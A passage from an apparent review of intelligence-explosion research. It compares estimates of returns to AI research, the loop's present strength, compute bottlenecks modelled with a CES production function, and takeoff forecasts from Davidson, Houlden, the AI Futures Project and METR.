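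Tadepalli estimates the automation return from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to better software. Based on the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli concludes that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research that still requires people.

That 60% estimate is fragile because it depends on only 15 tasks that take people more than four hours, the longest of which takes 18.5 hours. If we fit the same curve to all tasks longer than an hour, each doubling automates only about 30% of the remaining work. Neither fit includes research projects that take months, and METR's tasks have clearer goals than most research. With the 30% figure, the automation return would still be about 1.4, so this change alone would not bring it below 1.

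Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges:

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 (an explosion) | 49% |
| Only the automation return above 1 | 37% |
| Only the efficiency return above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The simulations are more useful for identifying which measurement matters most. Efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of them. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

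The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and that need could make an explosion less likely. If AI becomes better than any person at choosing research directions, the model counts this only as greater efficiency at that task, which could make an explosion seem less likely than it is. In the model, people always do some of the tasks, so it cannot show what would happen if AI did all of them.

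Tadepalli's figure of slightly more than 1 for returns is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 0.6 for loop strength. Cunningham and colleagues measure how much AI adds to research now, while Tadepalli asks what eventually happens if efficiency and automation keep improving as they have. A loop that is too weak to sustain acceleration today can become strong enough as AI takes over more of the work.

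### Loops through the rest of the economy

AI can also speed up its own development by earning money. Better models bring in revenue, which developers spend on more chips to train still better models. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) study such effects with a model of *innovation networks*, in which research in one sector can make research in other sectors more productive.

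They put the strength of every link into a matrix and calculate its dominant eigenvalue, which must be above 1 for growth to accelerate. As in Burtsev's calculation for several labs, the eigenvalue can be above 1 even when none of the network's loops could sustain itself alone.

Cunningham and colleagues apply the method to AI and find that the strengths of three loops add together: the software loop, one that works through larger training runs and more data, and one that works through more computing power for experiments and AI researchers.

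For example, suppose the software loop has a strength of 0.6. If capability is measured so that doubling training computation doubles it, and each 1% rise in capability increases a company's budget by 0.25%, the loop through larger training runs has a strength of 0.25. If r is 1 and two-thirds of research spending goes on computing power, the loop through experiments and AI researchers adds another 0.17. The total is 1.02, just enough for acceleration. This acceleration requires the supply of chips to grow, so it would not be a software intelligence explosion.

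The link from capability to money is hard to measure. Revenue at leading AI companies has roughly tripled each year, but investors fund much of their spending, so budgets reflect investors' expectations as well as revenue from current models. In the wider economy, the link still looks weak. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

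Economic loops also take longer than software loops. A company can install a better algorithm in days or weeks, but building a chip factory takes years. So economic loops could be strong enough to sustain acceleration and still add little in the first year or two.

### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

Using Cunningham and colleagues' model, the technology writer Ramez Naam concludes in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the present loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That puts its strength at 0.1 to 0.2 on their scale, well below their own rough figure of 0.6.

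The same model can produce both estimates from different inputs. The method based on research budgets gives 0.1 to 0.2 if companies spend 10% of their research budgets on running AI. The method based on productivity gives the same range if AI has made research 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, rather than four times. In a METR survey from early 2026, technical workers put their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean the loop must become roughly 4 to 7 times stronger. Naam's estimate therefore seems reasonable for early 2026, but it depends on numbers that are changing quickly.

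Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarizes the rest of Naam's case. AI can still automate only short pieces of research, and each increase in capability should speed up research by less than the one before. Keeping up the pace requires exponentially more money and computing power. Naam also saw no sign yet that progress was accelerating.

Exponential growth in the research effort needed for progress is compatible with acceleration, as long as better AI supplies the extra research. Even if r were 2, which is high enough for an explosion, each doubling of efficiency would require cumulative research effort to grow by 41%. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which means β is above zero. That is also compatible with an explosion, which requires only that β is less than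 λ.

Naam makes a different point about λ in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), which questions whether many AI agents working in parallel bring dramatic gains. Estimates of r come mostly from data on human researchers, who have different training and ideas. A million copies of one model might duplicate one another's work far more. If λ were half as large for AI agents as for people, r would also halve, and an estimate of 1.89 would fall to 0.95. But AI agents can share results quickly, which might reduce duplication.

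Naam wrote in September 2026 that progress isn't accelerating. That claim is now in dispute, because METR assessed Anthropic in November and found that progress had sped up, attributing most of the change to AI.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is much more optimistic about the loop in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), and expects superintelligence by 2030. According to Smith, Patel thinks AI research is like mathematics, where in about three years AI models went from making mistakes in simple addition to solving a Millennium Prize problem. In both fields, AI can practise thousands of times on problems whose answers a computer can check, and can find easy gains that people have missed. But Patel accepts that current models' lack of basic learning abilities limits their usefulness at work.

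Patel's argument is about the loop's future strength, so it could be right even if Naam is right that the loop is weak now. The comparison with mathematics works best for code that a computer can test quickly, and less well for a training method whose benefits appear only in a large and expensive model. Naam still expects AI to improve extremely fast compared with nearly any other technology, and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

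### Why the estimates disagree

Acceleration requires every quantity in this table to be above 1, and Tadepalli's model requires both of its returns to be above 1 together.

| Source | What it measures | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | r for chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | r for computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | r for computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
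| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | r for language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Forethought | r across several areas of software | – | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Tadepalli | Automation return | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Present strength of the software loop | 0.6 | – |
| Naam | Present strength of the software loop | – | 0.1–0.2 |

The estimates that disagree most measure different things. Values of r describe what would happen if AI did all the research, and most of the central estimates are a little above 1. The last two rows describe the loop while people still do much of the work, and both are below 1. All of these estimates could be right, in which case AI research is not yet accelerating by itself but might do so once it is automated.

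Estimates of r differ partly because they come from different fields, and chess programs may be a poor guide to language models. They also differ in what counts as research effort. In the earlier example, changing that definition moved r from 4.8 to 0.86. Whether to count computing power for experiments depends on how much progress AI researchers could make without more of it.

The two estimates of present strength differ mainly in how much AI now adds to research. Companies could help narrow the difference by publishing what they spend on running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest experiments that measure how much a better model increases a research team's output, or that randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing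 power, or both.

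## Would a fixed supply of computing power stop the loop?

Researchers need computing power, or *compute*, to find out which of their ideas work. Testing a new training method means training a model with it, and a company with a fixed number of chips can run only so many tests. If better software gave the company a million AI researchers, they would all have to share those chips. Most estimates of the returns to AI research nevertheless assume that more AI researchers mean more research.

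A fixed supply of computing power is a strong objection to the idea of a *software intelligence explosion*, in which better software alone keeps AI progress accelerating. AI systems doing the research could at first waste less compute on badly designed experiments. Once they had removed that waste, adding more of them would help little, and progress would slow because each new idea would take more experiments to find.

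### A ceiling on the speed of research

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson states the objection using a formula that economists call the *constant-elasticity production function*:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here Y is the speed of software progress, K is the compute available for research, L is human or AI research labour, and α is the weight of compute. Y, K and L all start at 1. The *substitution parameter* ρ measures how easily labour can replace compute. If ρ is 1, they are interchangeable. If ρ is 0, the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α), so extra labour always helps, but each addition helps less. If ρ is below 0, progress has a maximum speed for any given amount of compute.

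To find that maximum, keep K at 1 and let L grow without limit. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks to zero, which leaves

maximum Y = α^(1/ρ).

With equal weights, α is 1/2 and the maximum is 2^(−1/ρ). For ρ = −0.2, that is 2⁵, or 32. The table shows how many times faster progress becomes as labour grows.

| Research labour multiplied by | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
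| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 10 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 20 | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | No maximum | 32 | 5.7 | 2 |

Economists' estimates of ρ in other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the maximum speedup between about 2 and 100 times. One estimate for American manufacturing is −0.4. If AI research were like manufacturing, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could make progress only about six times faster.

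The maximum also depends on the weights. Davidson uses equal weights for simplicity, but if compute had a weight of two-thirds, the maximum for ρ = −0.2 would fall from 32 to about 7.6.

### How the ceiling ends the acceleration

To see what such a ceiling does to the loop, put Y in place of research effort in Jones's law from the previous section:

dA/dt = kA^(1−β) × Y^λ.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, so labour grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, A. Once Y is near its maximum, it is almost constant, and the equation becomes a power law with p = 1 − β. If ideas get harder to find, β is positive and p is below 1. Efficiency still grows without limit, so the loop diverges mathematically, but the percentage growth rate falls towards zero, so in practice the loop stalls.

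The next table gives the percentage growth rate of efficiency as a multiple of the starting rate, with equal weights, λ = 1 and β = 0.3. These values make r equal to 3.3, which is high enough for the loop to accelerate at first.

| Efficiency gain so far | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 100-fold | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.98 |
| 10,000-fold | 6.3 | 0.97 | 0.34 |
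| 1,000,000-fold | 16 | 0.37 | 0.09 |

Growth stops accelerating after a 69-fold gain in efficiency if ρ is −0.2, and after an 8-fold gain if ρ is −0.4. The research organisation Epoch AI had claimed that a ρ of −0.4 would end an explosion before efficiency improved tenfold. Davidson was unsure where that figure came from, but this example gives a similar one.

A fixed supply of compute can prevent acceleration even if it puts no ceiling on research effort. If ρ is 0 and the weights are equal, doubling labour raises research effort by only 41%, so acceleration requires r to be above 2 instead of 1. The highest published central estimate of r in the previous section is 1.89, which would be too low. Davidson nevertheless thinks returns are comfortably high enough for an explosion if ρ is 0.

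### One dataset, two answers

The estimates of ρ from other industries may not apply to AI, so Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates it from data on AI companies. The data consist of 27 observations from between 2014 and 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek.

They estimated the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ), from how companies respond to prices. If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute well enough that progress has no maximum speed, whereas a σ below 1 implies a maximum. When the price of compute halves relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs should multiply its compute per employee by 2^σ.

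In the basic model, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor (σ) is 2.58, so halving the relative price of compute would lead companies to use about six times as much compute per employee. That suggests AI researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips.

Their alternative model assumes that researchers need experiments almost as large as the company's biggest training runs. The relevant input is then research compute divided by training compute, which is roughly the number of such experiments the company can run. In this model, the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were exactly zero, extra researchers would not speed up progress without more experiments.

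The assumption about experiment size reverses the conclusion because it determines whether experiments became cheaper or more expensive relative to wages. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it. If experiments can be small, companies seem to have been replacing labour with a cheaper input. But the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment of nearly their size became more expensive relative to wages. If experiments must be that large, companies spent a larger share of their budgets on them even as their price rose, so they probably cannot easily do without them.

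The data are too weak to settle which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they used a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year, which makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

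The basic model also has problems. If it were correct, adding training compute to the calculation should not change σ, but it does. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, σ in the basic model fell to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1, though they describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check they ran. With equal weights, that value would limit the speedup to about 325 times.

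They also urge caution because the sample is so small, the headcounts include staff who do no research, and many wage figures come from sources such as job advertisements. Their model treats all researchers as equally skilled, so it can't show whether better researchers need less compute.

### Could AI researchers manage with fewer chips?

Davidson thinks ρ for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0, which would make compute less of a bottleneck than in most industries. One reason is that manufacturing is a poor comparison. AI researchers can run a smaller experiment or stop a failing one early, but a washing-machine factory has no obvious equivalent.

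The estimates from other industries also tend to come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion could multiply AI labour by many thousands. With equal weights, doubling labour speeds up progress by 41% if ρ is 0, 40% if ρ is −0.2 and 38% if it is −0.4. These differences would be very hard to detect in economic data, even though adding labour can speed up progress without limit if ρ is 0 but by a factor of at most about six if it is −0.4.

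Estimates of ρ over longer periods tend to be closer to 0, perhaps because companies eventually reorganise to make better use of plentiful labour. Davidson suggests that AI researchers could reorganise in days or weeks. That seems possible for their own software, but they would still have to wait for long experiments to finish.

Another reply is that the AI systems doing research would become better as well as more numerous. They could choose more promising ideas and design experiments that let them learn more per chip. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight human AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its top employee. The median guess was six times, already slightly above the maximum for ρ = −0.4. A sceptic can reply that even a perfectly chosen experiment needs some compute. Davidson considers a maximum speedup below 10 implausible,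 but accepts that a sceptic could reasonably defend one.

Davidson also expects experiments to need less computing power. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The loop then increases both inputs to research, the AI researchers and the experiments. If both grow in proportion to A, so does Y, whatever the value of ρ. The ceiling disappears, and acceleration again requires only that r is above 1.

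Sceptics can answer that researchers need experiments close to the frontier, and that better algorithms don't let them run more of these. If a company uses each gain to train a more capable model, its largest training run still takes as much compute as before, and so does an experiment a tenth of that size.

Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of compute. If these experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it hasn't. This is good evidence against a strict bottleneck but weaker evidence about progress with fixed compute, because some algorithms became more valuable as training runs grew.

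Davidson lists his replies roughly in increasing order of importance. The last is that there are several ways to improve AI, and superintelligence requires only one that doesn't depend on compute-heavy experiments. Better scaffolds might be one, although the underlying model often limits how much they help.

Davidson takes the objection seriously. He gives a 10–40% chance that better software could increase *effective training compute* 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Effective training compute combines the amount of compute with the efficiency of the algorithms.

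### Do small experiments predict large ones?

In a guest article for Epoch AI, Josephson says a key point of disagreement is whether algorithmic improvements found on small models also work on large ones. If they do, AI researchers could test many more ideas with the same chips.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was about 6 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 operations and 28 times as efficient at 10^17. At the scale of the 2017 models that introduced it, it was an estimated 91 times as efficient. Small experiments would therefore have shown that the Transformer was better, but not how much better, and they would show no benefit from a method that helps only in large runs.

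Other improvements are easier to find with little compute. In training experiments with small language models, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found that methods such as FlashAttention and layer normalization improved efficiency even when compute was very limited. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips could keep looking for such improvements, but nobody knows how many remain.

Methods that work better at larger scale can inflate estimates of r, as the previous section noted. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations in 2026 and finds that its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 to match it, a gain of about 3.3 times. With only the 10^25 operations it used in 2025, the new algorithms would have brought a gain of 2.5 times.

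Davidson says the effect is small if companies measure progress over short periods. But in this example it would reduce an estimate of r by about a quarter, enough to lower it from 1.2 to 0.9. He wants AI companies to publish the data needed to correct for it.

### How to measure the bottleneck

Experiments inside AI companies could measure substitutability more directly. Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised trials. For example, a company could randomly assign different compute budgets to similar research teams and compare their progress.

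To estimate ρ, a trial would have to give teams very different compute budgets. With equal weights and no duplication of work, a team with half the usual compute should progress at 71% of the normal speed if ρ is 0 and 69% if ρ is −0.4. No realistic trial could detect that difference. With a hundredth of the usual compute, the speeds would be 10% and 4%, which would be easier to tell apart. The company also would not have to hire a hundred times as many researchers to get the same ratio of researchers to compute.

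In another experiment, teams could look for improvements using only small models and then test those improvements in a much larger training run. This would show how well small experiments predict large ones, but only a few companies could afford to repeat it at the frontier. Neither experiment could show what researchers far better than today's would achieve with the same chips.

Smaller experiments can still show where past gains came from. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public training data and model recipes from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better models. Their largest training runs used only 10^19 operations, so the balance may differ at the frontier. If it is similar there, the loop depends heavily on how much compute AI systems need to produce and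 filter better data.

### Better algorithms with more compute

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in AI capabilities over the past few years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that amount in any one training run. But he considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

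Kaplan's statement is evidence that progress doesn't require ever larger training runs, but not that progress could continue with a fixed supply of chips, because Anthropic's total compute was growing very quickly. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that compute served customers, but the company's researchers did not have a fixed supply.

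This makes it hard to tell how much AI itself has sped up research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI makes research labour four times as productive, progress becomes 2.1 times as fast with the same compute, or four times as fast if research compute also quadruples. Tadepalli argues that a company with more productive researchers has a strong reason to buy more compute for them. Allowing for this lowers the estimate of AI's share of Anthropic's recent acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half.

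*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. This doesn't answer the objection either, because Anthropic doesn't expect its compute to be frozen.

A government could limit research compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies use no more than 15% of their compute to make models more capable, down from 64% in their example. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. If so, a large cut in research compute would slow the loop without stopping it, but the estimate depends on assumptions about how much compute matters to AI progress.

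### When AI pays for more chips

AI companies can also raise the maximum speed of research by spending revenue on more chips. If ρ is negative and AI labour is plentiful, doubling compute doubles that maximum. When compute grows by a constant percentage each year, efficiency eventually does too, doubling r times for every doubling of compute. For example, if r is 1 and compute grows 2.6-fold a year, so does efficiency. The loop no longer stalls, but it can't keep accelerating unless the growth of compute accelerates too.

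The total supply of compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, while Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year. At constant prices, a company can keep growing its compute fourfold a year only by taking a larger share of the total. If both rates continued, a company that started with 5% of the world's compute would need all of it after about seven years.

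Beyond that point, the industry would have to produce chips faster. Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year, so a large acceleration would require dramatic changes in the economy. If spending doubled every year, it would pass $100 trillion within seven years, close to the world's current annual output. Cheaper chips or AI-built factories could lower the cost of expansion, but it would still be slow.

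Research also has to compete with customers for chips. Jaime Sevilla found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. When chips are scarce, a company has to choose between using them to earn money for future expansion and using them to run experiments now.

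## Which assumptions divide the takeoff forecasts?

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability at research to far beyond it. Forecasts of its length range from days to about a decade. Most of that spread comes from four assumptions: how strongly better AI speeds up further progress, how long each cycle takes, how far AI can improve, and which inputs can limit the loop.

### Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano

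In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated online whether an AI system could improve itself very quickly, which Hanson doubted. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky later compared the question to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction's growth depended on k, the average number of neutrons that each neutron went on to produce. The reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons came out late. Without that delay, the same k would have doubled the output every tenth of a second. The feedback was strong enough for the reaction to grow, but the cycle time was long enough for Enrico Fermi's team to shut it down.

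Yudkowsky expects AI to have a k well above 1 and short delays. He assumes that extra thinking doesn't bring steeply diminishing returns. His evidence is that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken to reach *Homo erectus*. He also assumes that an AI system can reinvest its gains in its own software and in more hardware. People have never been able to use science or farming to redesign their brains, so human history would understate what AI can do.

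The evidence from evolution is the weaker part of the argument, because how quickly natural selection improved one line of apes is a poor guide to how quickly researchers run out of ideas. Where economists have measured research directly, each gain has usually taken more effort than the last. The premise about reinvestment has held up better, since AI systems now write much of the code for their successors.

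Hanson has predicted that machine intelligence could make the world economy double every month to every year, but he doubts that one team could do this alone. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's description of the scenario he rejects, in which a small team with tiny resources finds one big innovation in AI software and quickly pulls ahead. Hanson thinks most progress comes from many small innovations in many places. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his argument that growth rates have been fairly steady because single innovations are tiny compared with the world economy. Hanson expects the next transition to take roughly a decade, based on past changes such as the Industrial Revolution.

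The best reply to Hanson is that a loop can accelerate through small innovations if enough of them happen inside one company. A developer with a million AI researchers could make thousands of small improvements and keep them secret. Anthropic already guards its methods closely. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers speed up. But secrecy has not yet given any company a long lead. The leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which fits Hanson's picture better than Yudkowsky's.

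Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that change would be fast but continuous. He reasoned mainly that many people are trying to build useful AI, so before anyone builds a system that transforms the world, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already very valuable. As a test, he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He also answered the argument that AI could pull ahead suddenly because humans did so in evolution. Apes had not been selected for technological ability, he argued, so humans could advance suddenly once natural selection happened to favour the right abilities, whereas AI developers aim at those abilities from the start.

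Christiano's premise is persuasive about capability but less so about economic output. If AI companies automate their own research first, capability could rise smoothly and very quickly while hospitals, farms and factories barely change. The four-year doubling might then not come first. Continuous progress can also cross a threshold. Fermi's team added uranium to the pile one layer at a time, and the chain reaction could grow on its own once k passed 1.

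### Davidson's model of 2023

None of these arguments gives the length of a takeoff in months. In 2023, Tom Davidson tried to estimate it with a compute-centric model. He divided research on software and hardware into many tasks and assumed that AI would automate more of them as effective training compute grew. The key input was the gap in effective compute between a system able to do 20% of the tasks and one able to do all of them, with a narrower gap producing a faster takeoff.

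With Davidson's own settings, the model predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2040, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). With newer data, it gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Faster algorithmic progress explains most of the change, according to a retrospective by the writer Scott Alexander quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Davidson was close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power a dollar would buy, but algorithms improved by about 200% a year instead of the expected 30%. Over ten years, a 200% annual rate compounds to a 59,000-fold gain, compared with 14-fold at 30%.

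### Davidson and Houlden's simulations

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start later, at the point where AI can do all AI research. They define this as being able to replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Computing power stays fixed from then on. Three parameters drive most of the results:

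- **Initial speedup.** Software progress at once becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as it has recently been, with a median of 8.
- **Returns to research, r.** The value ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- **Distance to the ceiling.** Software can improve by the equivalent of 6 to 16 years of recent AI progress, with a median of 11.

A fourth, less important parameter is how many times the pace of progress doubles when the amount of research labour doubles. Davidson and Houlden use 0.15 to 0.6, with a median of 0.3. Call it d. After each doubling of software, the model applies the rule

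next doubling time = this doubling time × 2^(d × (1/r − 1)),

and then lowers r by a fixed amount, chosen so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. Doublings get quicker while r is above 1 and slower once it falls below.

Davidson and Houlden ran their model many times with values drawn from these ranges. They estimate about a 60% chance that software alone compresses at least three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it compresses at least ten. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and warn against trusting the exact numbers.

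### Which input matters most?

Davidson and Houlden assume that software has been doubling every three months and has supplied half of all AI progress. A year of overall progress therefore equals eight software doublings, and a ceiling 11 years of progress away is 88 doublings away. In a single run with every input at its median, the fastest year contains 4.4 years of progress. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time while the others stay at their medians.

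| Input changed | Low value | Years of progress in the fastest year | High value | Years of progress in the fastest year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 11 |
| Initial speedup | 2 | 1.3 | 32 | 6.7 |
| Years of progress to the ceiling | 6 | 3.4 | 16 | 5.2 |
| Effect of doubling labour, d | 0.15 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 4.5 |

Returns to research (r) change the result most. When r is 0.4, progress slows so quickly that the year after full automation brings no more progress than a recent year. When r is 3.6, software reaches its ceiling in about eight months. The result is then 11 years of progress because that is how far away the ceiling is assumed to be, and it would be 6 or nearly 16 with the other ceilings. The height of the ceiling therefore matters a great deal, but only if feedback is strong.

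In the median run, most of the progress comes from the initial jump in pace, not from feedback. If software progress stayed at eight times its recent pace, a year would contain four years of progress. Feedback adds only another 0.4 years, because r starts at 1.2 and falls below 1 after about 15 doublings.

That depends on r falling steadily from the first day. Davidson and Houlden accept that this assumption could be badly wrong in either direction. If r instead stayed at 1.2 until software reached the ceiling, all 11 years of progress would fit into about ten and a half months. The assumed path of r can therefore matter as much as its starting value, and nobody has data on that path.

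The starting value of r is uncertain too. Davidson and Houlden start from an estimate of 1.4 from computer vision. They raise it to 4 because better training also makes AI more capable and their data leave out later improvements such as scaffolds. Then they lower it to 3 because experiments would get no new computing power, to 1.7 because some past gains needed ever larger training runs, and to 1.2 because ideas will have become harder to find by 2030. Several of these steps are guesses, and without the last one, r would be 1.7.

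Cycle time hardly affects the model's results. In a version where developers have to retrain each new system, the chance of three years of progress in one year stays at 57%. But this version lets training runs keep getting shorter, with no minimum length. Fixed computing power limits the loop more, but in the model it sets no maximum speed for progress. People who expect a compute bottleneck dispute that assumption.

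### The AI Futures Project's moving dates

The AI Futures Project builds its model around *research taste*, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. In this model, AI first automates coding, then research taste, and then improves itself without human researchers. Once coding is automated, further improvements in coding help less and less because experiments must wait for computing power. Each doubling of AI capability can still come faster than the last if AI's research taste improves more quickly than good ideas run out, which the project calls a "taste-only singularity". In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 30% chance that AI would go from automated coding to superintelligence within a year.

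The project's dates have moved in both directions.

| Date | Forecast | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* shows takeoff during 2027 | – |
| December 2025 | Full coding automation comes 3–5 years later than in the previous model | A new model of how much AI speeds up research |
| April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 | Faster growth in the length of coding tasks that AI can do |
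| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | New methods based on coding speed and revenue |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace all human researchers is likely in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, who wrote *AI 2027* (2025), later stressed that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. The move towards later dates in December 2025 came mostly from changes to the forecasting model, not from new evidence about AI, which shows that the choice of equations can shift a forecast by years. The dates then moved earlier again, at first because of new data. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, cite newly tested AI models that stayed on the faster trend that began in 2024.

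In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they were somewhat more confident. They had also added the time needed to retrain AI systems, which somewhat slowed the takeoff they forecast. Their dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

The largest surprise came less than three months later, when METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it historically had, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that happening by November. They now estimate a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

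Extending the recent rate of progress, with no further acceleration, still gives AI that can replace human researchers by the end of 2027, so doubting that the loop will accelerate isn't enough to dismiss the new date. A better objection is that the measurement may overstate AI's contribution. If AI caused only half of a doubling in pace (on a logarithmic scale), it sped up progress by a factor of about 1.4, which is much closer to the model's prediction.

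In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) criticizes the extrapolation on different grounds. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the *AI 2027* scenario implies tasks more than 100 times as long as those AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. Real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, so this is a serious reason for caution about forecasts based on task length. It is a weaker objection to the November forecast, which relies mainly on the pace of progress at Anthropic.

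Davidson drew a more cautious conclusion from the same METR report. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he says it made him expect full automation much sooner but only moderately changed his view of the takeoff afterwards. Better models seem to add far more research labour than he had thought. The speedup at Anthropic also counts against the most extreme view of compute bottlenecks, because growth in training compute had not sped up. But it doesn't test the view he finds more plausible, that compute would cap progress at several times today's pace. He thinks an intelligence explosion "could still go either way".

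A simpler model gives later dates but still predicts large effects. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters, while the AI Futures Project's model uses 33. It leaves out full coding automation and superhuman research taste. In most runs, AI still becomes between a thousand and ten million times as efficient by 2035. The model was published in February, before the faster progress METR later measured at Anthropic.

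### The arguments of 2026

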